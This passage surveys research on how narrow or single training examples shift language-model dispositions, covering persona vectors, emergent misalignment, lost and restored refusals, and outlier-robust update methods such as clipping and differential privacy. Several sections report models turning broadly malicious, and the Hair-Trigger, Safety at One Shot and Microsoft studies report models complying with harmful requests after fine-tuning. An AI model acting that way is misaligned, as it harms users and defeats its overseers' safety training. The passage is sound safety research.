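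Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) over flattering answers and (1, 2) over frank ones. The persona vector for flattery would be the difference, (4, 0), and projecting a new text's activations onto that direction would give their first number. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the vector while the model writes to make it more flattering, or subtract one to make it less so.

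A direction found this way might reflect the subject of the answers instead of the speaker's character. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controlled for this by having a model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects. The resulting directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

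The same projection can screen training data. If a dataset's answers score 4.5 for flattery and the model's own answers to the same questions would score 1.5, training on the dataset should make the model more flattering. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to every stage of a model's training to find which datasets most strongly activate a direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It first checks that steering with the direction can both increase and decrease sycophancy.

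Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well a persona direction tracks a change in behaviour in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. One feature in GPT-4o responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". They then trained copies of GPT-4o on good or bad answers in several fields. The rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the copies that became misaligned from those that didn't. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the team's behavioural tests still found nothing wrong at that level. The feature is therefore a useful early warning, but it can only be measured this way after a model has trained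 on the data.

These directions seem to exist well before a model is trained to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in pretraining, when a model learns from general text, and that the early versions can still steer the finished assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. An ordinary assistant already contains much of what it needs to play a bad character, so new training may only have to strengthen what is there.

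### What thousands of narrow examples do

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a narrow lesson changing a broad disposition. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

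The most informative control used almost the same code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the insecure code can't have been the whole cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad advice in eight fields, again with 6,000 examples in each. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The team also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 1,500 of the health answers (25%) or 4,500 of the code answers (75%) were bad.

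In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked when misalignment appeared as they trained 12 open models for one pass through 5,400 coding examples. They used batches of 128, so each example contributed to one update together with 127 others. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. Wherever misalignment appeared, it came late. The last safe version dated from between step 8 and step 36 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples. By then the models had learned, on average, 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code.

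Unsafe behaviour can also spread in smaller models, however. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical or sports advice, and in all five the unsafe behaviour spread to cooking, cybersecurity and other subjects. Training on insecure code may simply be a weak way to cause this spread.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found a regular relationship between how often a model misbehaves on the subject it trained on and how often it misbehaves elsewhere. They converted each rate to a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, using the function Φ⁻¹, and plotted one against the other. The points fell close to a straight line:

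Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

For example, suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time on the trained subject would give them 1.3% of the time on other subjects. With a rate of 50% on the trained subject, the rate on other subjects would be 16%, and with 98% it would be 59%.

For 14 pairs of subjects, the line explained at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings. It was less accurate for a model left out of the fit, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. A model that had learned its narrow lesson weakly also showed little of the trait elsewhere.

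If the line also holds for single updates, an extreme example could shift a broad trait only by first having a strong effect on its own subject. But every point on the line comes from a fine-tuning run on many examples, and a single very large update might not fit it.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf tested whether the persona direction causes the spread. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers broadly misaligned. Nadaf then repeated the training while removing a small set of persona directions from the model's activations, and the rate fell to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without training it on bad advice, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

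This is strong evidence that the directions are involved, but the first result has a serious weakness. With the directions removed, the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have stopped the model from portraying any bad character, in which case the result doesn't show how a lesson about one subject spreads to others.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of coding examples, one insecure and one secure, to see which had a gradient more like those of the misaligned model's harmful answers. The insecure example was closer in 86.5% of pairs for a misaligned Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model; chance would give 50%. So the gradient overlap that explains forgetting may also help explain how a trait spreads, at least in some models.

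For an online system, the start of training matters most. Nadaf calculated the first update that the Adam optimizer would make on the insecure code and measured how far it would shift the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This update would already shift the model that way, about 7% more than an update on the educational version of the same code. But ordinary harmless conversation would shift it even further than the insecure code. Nadaf calculated the update from a whole dataset, so the result is only weak evidence of what one example would do.

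The 7% difference didn't show up in what the models wrote. After 375 updates, Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three other explanations: training strengthens a persona the model already has, the model draws conclusions from the intention or context the data implies, or misalignment spreads because of properties of the training process itself. The paper treats the question as open. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's activations on a question before training can partly predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the training.

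The second explanation would make a single example less dangerous. One piece of insecure code could be a mistake, while 6,000 are hard to explain except by malice or incompetence. Nadaf found some support for this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. The mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the subjects' separate effects could explain, but the difference wasn't clear in the answers the models actually gave.

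### How easily the change reverses

Reversing a change in disposition can take far fewer examples than the thousands that caused it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though training on code had caused the misalignment. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 updates.

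Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. Some of the apparent change in disposition may have been a response to the length of the answers.

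Lost refusals also come back quickly. Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on entirely harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples restored refusals in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 restored them after training on 5,000. Placing a fixed piece of text before the model's answer restored some refusals without any more training. The model must still have had most of what it needed to refuse, much as the 1980s addition network had kept what it learned about adding one.

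### One mathematics problem, 15,000 updates

A single example might be enough to bring out a disposition the model already has. The clearest demonstration involves an ability rather than a character trait. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2%.

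The gains extended to other branches of mathematics and, to a lesser degree, to general science questions. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly reports that one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

But the model attempted its one problem about 1.9 million times, over nearly 15,000 updates, to reach its best score. Each of the 1,860 rounds used 128 copies of the problem, with eight attempts at each copy, and made eight updates. Some problems needed far less training. With one number theory problem, the score reached 64.0% after 20 rounds, or 160 updates.

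One could reply that the model learned very little mathematics from the sail problem and mostly began to use ability it already had. Before training on it, the model could already do nearly all of the problem. It often reached the last step, the cube root of 2,048, and 57.8% of its attempts ended in the correct value, 12.7, rather than the slightly wrong official answer, 12.8.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried changing the reward, with results that support this reply:

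| What the training rewarded | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| The official answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| A wrong answer, 4 | 57.0% |
| An absurd answer, 929,725 | 64.4% |
| No answer at all, only more varied output | 63.4% |

About 70% of the improvement came without any information about the right answer. For some problems, much of the gain may have come from teaching the model to present its answers in the expected format, and the researchers found the same for training on the full set. The sail problem still gave a clear improvement beyond the gain from formatting.

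This reply explains the result, but the result still matters for dispositions. If a model can already write like a villain, an example that only brings out that behavior could do as much harm as one that teaches it from scratch.

### One refusal, ten updates

Restoring safety takes much less repetition. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged the safety of several models by training them on 100 harmful examples. They then trained each model on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant politely declines. Each model made ten passes through this example, for a total of about ten updates. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

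| Model | Before the damage | After the damage | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

These models kept their other abilities, so they did not score zero by refusing everything. Llama, for example, had been trained to write database queries and scored 98.3% on that task both before and after the repair. OpenAI's training service requires at least ten examples, so the team used ten for GPT-4.1.

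Zhang, He and colleagues chose the exchange from 256 candidates, but the choice wasn't critical. Several different refusals, each used alone, changed how a damaged Llama 2 model treated many other kinds of requests. The model had gone along with 95.2% of harmful requests. Training it on one refusal about a particular subject, such as privacy or malware, reduced that rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and each of three more general refusals reduced it to 0.3% or less.

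Their explanation is that nearly all refusals push the weights in the same few directions. They split the gradient of a safety example into separate directions, ordered by size, and found that the 20 largest held between 86% and 95% of its energy (the sum of the squared sizes). This alone isn't very surprising, because a short exchange has few tokens and each adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix. The stronger evidence is that these directions overlapped heavily with those from the whole set of refusals, by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one refusal may therefore have much the same effect as training on hundreds.

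*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports a similar result for a different disposition, declining to answer when a question has no answer. Training on one arithmetic question changed when a reasoning model abstains, including in other fields. The question's gradient pointed in much the same directions as those of unanswerable questions the model hadn't seen. It was nearly orthogonal to the gradients for deduction and for refusing harmful requests, so a single example can apparently change one disposition without changing others.

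These lessons all made the models more careful, but a single example can also make a model less careful, which is the danger from an outlier. Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that training on one prompt weakened refusals across unrelated categories in 15 models.

A single example can also shift a trait without changing the model's weights. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) fitted steering vectors to single examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite their work as evidence that one such vector is enough to cause broad misalignment. The fitting process adjusts the vector repeatedly until the model gives the desired answer, and removing the vector restores the model's normal behavior.

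### Testing a single update

Most of these studies train on their one example repeatedly, so they are better evidence of how much influence one example can have than of what a single update can do. An online system may encounter a highly unusual conversation only once.

The gap between ten updates and one may be smaller than it sounds, though. With Adam at its usual settings, an extreme gradient can push a parameter by about 32 normal steps in total, further than ten ordinary updates would move it. But repeated training can correct its direction because it recalculates the gradient after every step, while the outlier's push continues in its initial direction.

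A direct test would train two identical copies of a released assistant on the same stream of ordinary data, except that at one update, one copy would receive an extreme example in place of a normal one. Researchers would then ask both copies about subjects unrelated to the example and count refusals, lies and malicious answers. They would need to repeat this with many different examples, and with batches of one and of hundreds.

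A test of general ability would show whether the example had changed the model's disposition or damaged its abilities in general, as in the ROME collapses. A third copy, with its weights moved equally far in a random direction, would show whether the content of the example mattered or only the size of the update. All the copies would then continue training on ordinary data and be retested after 10, 100 and 1,000 updates to see how long any change lasted.

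Small changes would be easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in malicious answers from 1% to 3%, the researchers would need nearly 800 answers from each copy, and more if many of them answered the same question.

No published experiment seems to have done all this. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) comes closest in method. Speck and Shepard trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in groups whose models were identical for the first 199 updates. At update 200, when the learning rate was at its peak, they changed one of the 256 texts in the batch for all but one model in each group. The replacement text contained a short passage about a real person, a short passage about an invented person, or random characters. All the models in a group then trained on the same data until update 9,536.

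The models did learn from a single exposure. Fifty updates after seeing a passage, models in all eight groups gave each of its tokens a probability about 4% higher than models that had seen the other passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference, although they would have detected one as large as the early effect for the passage about the invented person.

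The weights showed the opposite pattern. Fifty updates after the replacement, the altered models had hardly moved away from their unaltered twins. By the end, the distance between twins was 44% of the distance between two models that had started from different random weights. This distance was almost the same whether the model had read a biography or random characters, and altered and unaltered models predicted new text about equally well. A large difference in weights is therefore poor evidence that an example has had a lasting effect on behaviour.

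Each of Speck and Shepard's replacement passages changed the batch's gradient by only about 2%, and even the random characters changed it by only 2.5%, so none was an outlier in the sense that matters most here. The model was also small and only 200 updates into its training, so it had not learned honesty or refusals that a passage could overwrite.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) tests dispositions after a single update on harmless data. Ordinary models stayed aligned at all three step sizes tested, except that Mistral 7B began to produce degenerate output at the largest. Models that the researchers had deliberately made fragile passed the same safety tests before the update but became misaligned after it at the two larger step sizes. One update can therefore overturn a disposition if the weights are already close to a tipping point, and testing the model's answers beforehand may not reveal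 that they are.

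## Limiting how far one example can move the system

Even the fragile models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* stayed aligned at the smallest step size, so an obvious precaution is to limit the size of the step any one example can cause. Statisticians faced the same problem with bad readings in small datasets. *LEARN* (2024), which proposes a loss for online learning with outliers, credits the pioneering work to Huber in 1964 and to Beaton and Tukey in 1974.

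### Huber, clipping and Tukey

The Huber loss grows with the square of the error up to a threshold, h, and linearly beyond it. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is therefore the same size for an error larger than h as for an error of exactly h.

Clipping leaves the loss alone and shortens the gradient. The usual version, norm clipping, measures the length of the whole gradient and scales it down if it is longer than h:

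g_clipped = g × min(1, h / length of g)

Tukey's loss goes further. As an error grows, its pull rises, falls again and reaches zero at a cut-off, c:

pull = error × (1 − (error/c)²)² if the error is smaller than c, and 0 otherwise

The table shows how far each method would move the delivery app's estimate, in minutes, at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Method | Error of 1 | Error of 10 | Error of 1,000 |
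|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Huber loss, h = 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Norm clipping, h = 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tukey's loss, c = 20 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0 |

The Huber loss and norm clipping give the same result here only because the app's prediction has a sensitivity of 1 to its single parameter. If the sensitivity were 20, an error of 10 would give a gradient of 200. The Huber loss would cut the error to 5 and the gradient to 100, which would still give a step of 10. Norm clipping would cut the gradient to 5 and the step to 0.5. But even that step would move the prediction by about 10 minutes, because the prediction changes 20 times as fast as the parameter.

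Tukey's loss protects the estimate best from the snowstorm but responds worst to a real change. If the restaurant moves and every delivery starts to take 60 minutes, each 30-minute error is past the cut-off, so the estimate stays at 30 minutes permanently. With the Huber loss, the estimate gets within 5 minutes of the new level after 50 orders. *LEARN* uses an "invex" loss, whose gradient is zero only where the loss is at its lowest, which rules out completely flat regions like the one in Tukey's loss.

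### Clipping each example or the whole batch

When a system averages gradients over a batch, the choice between clipping before and after averaging matters a lot. Suppose the restaurant has become slightly faster. In a batch of 100 orders, 99 arrive a minute earlier than the app estimated, and one arrives 1,000 minutes late. The gradient is +1 for each of the 99 ordinary orders and −1,000 for the late one.

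If the app clips each gradient at 5 before averaging, the result is (99 − 5)/100 = 0.94. The estimate falls by 0.094 minutes, nearly as much as it would without the outlier. If the app averages first, it gets (99 − 1,000)/100 = −9.01, which it clips to −5. The estimate rises by half a minute, the largest change the limit allows, even though 99 of the 100 orders would lower it.

Clipping a batch's average gradient limits the total step, but one example can still account for all of it. Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size h before averaging limits that example's contribution to h divided by the batch size. Many training programs clip only the average because calculating a separate gradient for every example takes more memory and time. SPAM also clips the combined gradient, so it has the same weakness. The two methods are identical in a system that updates on one example at a time.

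### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each example's contribution so that there is a guaranteed limit on how much any single record, however extreme, can change the final system. Cryptographers developed it in the 2000s for a different purpose, which was to stop anyone working out whether a particular person's record was in a dataset, but the same guarantee serves both.

A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

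P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The outcome can be any property of the trained system, including its dispositions. Suppose that without a certain record, training has a 1% chance of producing an assistant that helps with most harmful requests. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, however strange the record is. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times the original chance, which would allow a 1% risk to rise to 100%.

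The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It calculates a gradient for each example, clips each gradient to a length of at most h, adds them up, adds random noise to every entry of the total, and divides by the batch size. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one record changes the total by no more than h, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. For a single update, noise with a standard deviation of 5h is enough for the ε of 1 in the example.

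Anything calculated from the noisy update, including Adam's running averages, has the same protection. Running the system for longer doesn't weaken the guarantee if it uses each record in only one update, but replaying a record does.

The noise distorts each update more when batches are small. With h at 5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 25. In a batch of 100 orders at a learning rate of 0.1, this shifts the delivery app's estimate by about 0.025 minutes per update. With one order per update, it shifts the estimate by about 2.5 minutes, five times the largest step a snowstorm could cause under clipping. The formal guarantee therefore suits a product like Cursor's, which uses very large batches, much better than a system that learns from one conversation at a time.

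### Correcting just enough

The passive-aggressive algorithm, which Koby Crammer and colleagues published in 2006, sets the step by what the new example requires. If the prediction is within a chosen tolerance of the target, the algorithm changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the prediction within the tolerance:

w_new = w ± τ × x, where τ = excess error / (length of x)²

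Here x is the input, and the sign depends on whether the prediction was too low or too high. With a tolerance of 5 minutes, the delivery app would not change its estimate after an order that took 33 minutes. After the snowstorm order, its estimate would jump from 30 to 625 minutes, because the algorithm fully corrects any error beyond the tolerance.

One variant therefore caps τ at a constant, C. If C is 2, the snowstorm moves the app's estimate to 32 minutes. Another variant instead adds 1/(2C) to the denominator, which shrinks the correction without capping it. With the same C, the estimate would still jump by 476 minutes.

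### Filters that discount surprises

An engineer who tracks a vehicle from noisy position readings has a similar problem. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which stores an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. For a single quantity, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the error:

fraction = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the current estimate, and R is the variance of a typical reading. If P is one-ninth of R, the fraction is 0.1, as in the delivery app. The snowstorm would again add 60 minutes to the estimate. It would also reduce the estimate's variance by as much as an ordinary order would, because the reduction doesn't depend on how far the reading was from the estimate.

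Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, multiply each reading's precision, 1/R, by a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + error²/c²)

With c set to 10 minutes, an error of 1 minute moves the delivery estimate by 0.1 minutes, an error of 10 by 0.53 and an error of 1,000 by 0.01. This resembles Tukey's loss, except that the effect of a large error never quite reaches zero. A reading with almost no weight also adds almost no confidence, so later readings can still move the estimate about as much as they could have before.

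Duran-Martin and colleagues measure a corrupted reading's influence by comparing the filter's resulting estimate and uncertainty with those the true reading would have produced. They prove that this difference can grow without limit in the ordinary filter but not in theirs, which needs no more computation. In a tracking test where 5% of the readings were about double their true value, their filter followed the object correctly. Another robust filter also did, but took 3.7 times as long.

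They then used the method to train small neural networks (one hidden layer of 20 units) online, treating the weights as the quantity to track. They replaced 10% of the targets with random numbers between −50 and 50. Of the methods tested, only two versions of their filter had both a lower median error and a shorter running time than an online form of Adam. The computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so the full method is infeasible for a large language model.

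In a simulated weather system, they also compared their method with a filter based on the Huber loss. At well-chosen thresholds, the Huber filter and one of their filters behaved almost identically. At other thresholds the Huber filter did worse, because it still takes a clipped step towards every outlier. This sensitivity to the threshold matters when the size of a normal error isn't known in advance.

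The guarantee covers only bad readings. Duran-Martin and colleagues list sudden jumps in the tracked quantity itself as a limitation, as well as the need to know R beforehand. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) applies their filter to a model that also infers which of several hidden states the world is in, and reports that outliers can still badly distort that inference. After the snowstorm, such a delivery model might barely change its estimate but still infer that the restaurant had switched to a new state.

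### How many outliers a learner can tolerate

Regret is a learner's total error minus the total error of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. In *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) measure regret only on the examples that aren't outliers and study how much the outliers can increase it.

Their learner needs to know only the maximum number of outliers, k. It keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths so far and skips any example whose gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest length on the list. At least one length on the list must come from an ordinary example, so the learner never updates on a gradient more than twice as long as the longest ordinary one.

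Over T examples, the regret is at most

2DG × (√T + 2k + √k + 2)

D is the width of the range of allowed parameters, and G is the length of the largest ordinary gradient. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the outliers. Over a million examples, the bracket comes to 1,002 with no outliers, 1,005 with one and about 3,034 with 1,000. A single outlier has little effect in this setting, and outliers don't dominate until there are roughly √T of them.

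Van Erven and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to k. They let examples push up or down at random with equal force, then declare either all the upward or all the downward pushes among the first k to be outliers. The learner had no way to tell which pushes were outliers, because they were all the same size.

These bounds assume a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where the learner can get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bounds indicate what clipping can achieve in a simple case but don't guarantee the same for a language model.

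### Bounded steps in streaming reinforcement learning

The standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that failed when they had to learn from one experience at a time had no tight limit on how far one update could move the parameters as a whole. In the 2024 version of their work, Elsayed and colleagues added one called Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent (ObGD). It reduces the learning rate whenever the error, or the network's total sensitivity over recent steps, is large:

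learning rate = η / max(1, η × κ × max(1, |error|) × total sensitivity)

The sum of the absolute changes in all the parameters can then never exceed 1/κ. If κ were 2, the delivery app would take exactly the steps in the Huber row of the table.

*Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes ObGD as a shortcut for a line search. An ordinary line search tries a step, checks whether it overshoots, and keeps reducing the learning rate until it doesn't, while ObGD estimates a safe rate directly. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) assesses ObGD for robotics, and also a version that first rescales each parameter's sensitivity by a running measure of that sensitivity's usual size.

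Elsayed and colleagues have since replaced ObGD because all the parameters share its limit. If a network has d equally sensitive parameters, each can move by only 1/(κd), so learning slows as the network grows. Their new optimizer gives each parameter its own limit. It stores the largest recent update signal, v, for each parameter, lets that maximum fade slowly, and divides by it:

v_new = max(0.99995 × v_old, |u|)

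step = η × u / v_new

The signal u is the error times the parameter's recent sensitivity. Each update moves the parameter by η times u/v. Since v is never smaller than the magnitude of u, no parameter can move by more than η in one update. RMSProp would allow a move 31.6 times as large.

The drawback is a long slowdown in learning. If a parameter's usual signal is 1 and an outlier produces a signal of 1,000, the outlier's own step is no larger than normal, but the next ordinary step is a thousandth of its usual size. The stored maximum takes 13,863 updates to halve and about 138,000 to return to 1. That full recovery takes under 3% of a five-million-step robot simulation, but an assistant that updates once per conversation would need about 138,000 conversations.

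Without this optimizer, performance on a simulated four-legged robot became severely unstable and collapsed. The optimizer still let the robot adapt to real changes when Elsayed and colleagues switched the floor between high grip and almost none every two million steps. On all eight return visits to a surface, the robot ended up doing at least as well as on its previous visit. The test doesn't isolate the limit on each update from the rest of the method, but it shows that a system with a firm limit can still learn about a changed world.

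### Small steps in the wrong direction

Norm clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so if a conversation pushes a model towards lying, a clipped update still pushes it that way, but less far. How much this helps depends on how far the weights must move to produce the behaviour. Zhang, He and colleagues damaged the safety of models and then restored it with about ten ordinary updates on a single refusal. A limit that holds each update to its normal size would therefore not have prevented a similar change in the harmful direction.

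The effects of repeated outliers still add up. Twenty snowstorm orders in a row move the Huber version of the delivery app by 10 minutes. Differential privacy's guarantee weakens faster, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records and the bound grows exponentially with ε. At an ε of 1 per record, five similar records can multiply the chance of a bad outcome by up to 148.

Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, show that this can be much worse for a learner that speeds up when its gradients agree. They gave such a learner the task of settling on the value 1 and reversed the sign of its gradient in 20 of 400 rounds. Its output moved away from 1 exponentially. Each reversed gradient was the same size as a true one, so clipping would not have changed any of them. Their remedy adds a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from zero.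 If zero represents a default behaviour and the size of a normal gradient is known, the learner never does much worse than that default, however many gradients are corrupt.

A limit on how much an update changes the current prediction can also fail to prevent damage elsewhere. When that prediction barely responds to changes in the network's weights, Sharifnassab and colleagues' method takes a large step to correct it, which may greatly alter the network's behaviour in other situations. They tested a safeguard against this, but it did not improve results on their benchmarks.

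### When an outlier moves the threshold

Setting a fixed threshold requires knowing the normal size of an error, so many systems estimate that size as they go. An outlier can then distort the estimate. If the threshold is the largest gradient so far, the first snowstorm raises it to 600, and the gradient from the second is applied in full.

Sharifnassab and colleagues clip errors at 20 times their long-run root mean square. They include the new error in that average, with a weight of 0.0002, before calculating the threshold, so a large error raises its own threshold. If errors are normally about 1 and an error of 1,000 occurs, the mean square jumps from 1 to 201 and the threshold from 20 to about 284. However large the outlier, at least 28% of it remains after clipping, since 20 × √0.0002 is 0.28. In their tests, removing the clipping made almost no difference, so the benchmarks may have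 contained few errors extreme enough to matter.

It would be safer to calculate the threshold from past errors, clip the new error, and then add the clipped value to the average. The outlier would count as 20, and the threshold would rise by about 4%. But the system would also adapt more slowly to a real change in the scale of errors. If errors of 1,000 became normal, it would keep clipping them for about 100 updates.

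Zhang and Cutkosky's threshold doubles only after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it, where k is the number of corrupt gradients the designer expects, so k outliers alone cannot raise it. If k is 2 and the threshold starts at 20 minutes, the delivery app would need 15 orders with 600-minute errors before it accepted such errors in full.

### Pellets and ghosts

Clipping also changes what a system learns from perfectly good data. Suppose one order in ten really does take 130 minutes, because it goes to a distant suburb, and the rest take 30. The average is 40 minutes. With the Huber threshold at 5, the app's estimate settles where the pulls balance:

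0.9 × (estimate − 30) = 0.1 × 5

This gives 30.6 minutes, which may be the better number for telling a typical customer how long to wait. But it is badly wrong for working out how many couriers to hire, and more data won't correct it.

The best-known example is the original deep Q-network, DQN, which learned many Atari games with one set of training settings, partly because its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but after clipping each is worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while one trained on the real scores learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

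The second agent also used Pop-Art to rescale its targets. Removing the clipping alone didn't work, because the gradients differed so much between games that no single learning rate suited them all. The unclipped agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games. The median difference was 0.4%, but it scored much higher in some games and substantially lower in others.

One of the losses was in Time Pilot, where the unclipped agent went straight for a valuable mothership and so advanced quickly to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Both agents gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, so learning from the real scores led the unclipped one to a poor long-term strategy.

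Clipping removes differences between penalties in the same way. If an assistant's training limits every penalty to −1, leaking a customer's password may receive the same penalty as writing a clumsy sentence. A limit meant to protect the assistant's honesty or discretion from one freak reward could therefore also keep it from learning how much worse some failures are than others.

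## Protecting established behaviour during an update

Clipping shortens a step regardless of what the step would damage. Other methods protect what a system has already learned by making important parameters harder to move, mixing old material into the training, or turning the update away from directions that would make old answers worse. Researchers designed most of these methods for networks that learn one task after another, and tested them on sequences of tasks without deliberately extreme examples. We therefore have to infer how they would handle a single huge step mainly from their formulas.

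### A spring with no tension

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After a network has learned one task, EWC records its parameters, θ*, and estimates how much each one matters to that task. While the network learns the next task, it minimizes

new error + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

F comes from the Fisher information matrix. It is large for a parameter if a small change to it would sharply raise the error on the old task. λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter more to the old task.

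The gradient of the EWC penalty is λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*), which is zero while the parameters are at their old values. So with ordinary gradient training, the first update is the same with EWC as without it, however large λ is. If ordinary learning has already moved the parameters slightly, the penalty pulls them back, but the pull doesn't grow with the size of the outlier. In the delivery app, with the penalty centred on 30 minutes, the snowstorm order still moves the estimate to 90.

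The spring speeds recovery afterwards. If λF is 4, each ordinary 30-minute order halves the excess, and the estimate is back within a minute of 30 after 6 orders, instead of 39 without the spring. But the spring resists real changes just as strongly. If the restaurant moves and every order starts to take 60 minutes, the estimate settles at 36.

A stronger pull toward the old estimate isn't necessarily safer, because the correction can overshoot. With λF at 99 and the same learning rate of 0.1, the first ordinary order after the storm would move the estimate from 90 minutes to −510.

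The app could instead solve for the estimate that minimizes the snowstorm's error and the penalty together. At that point the two pulls balance:

630 − θ = λF × (θ − 30)

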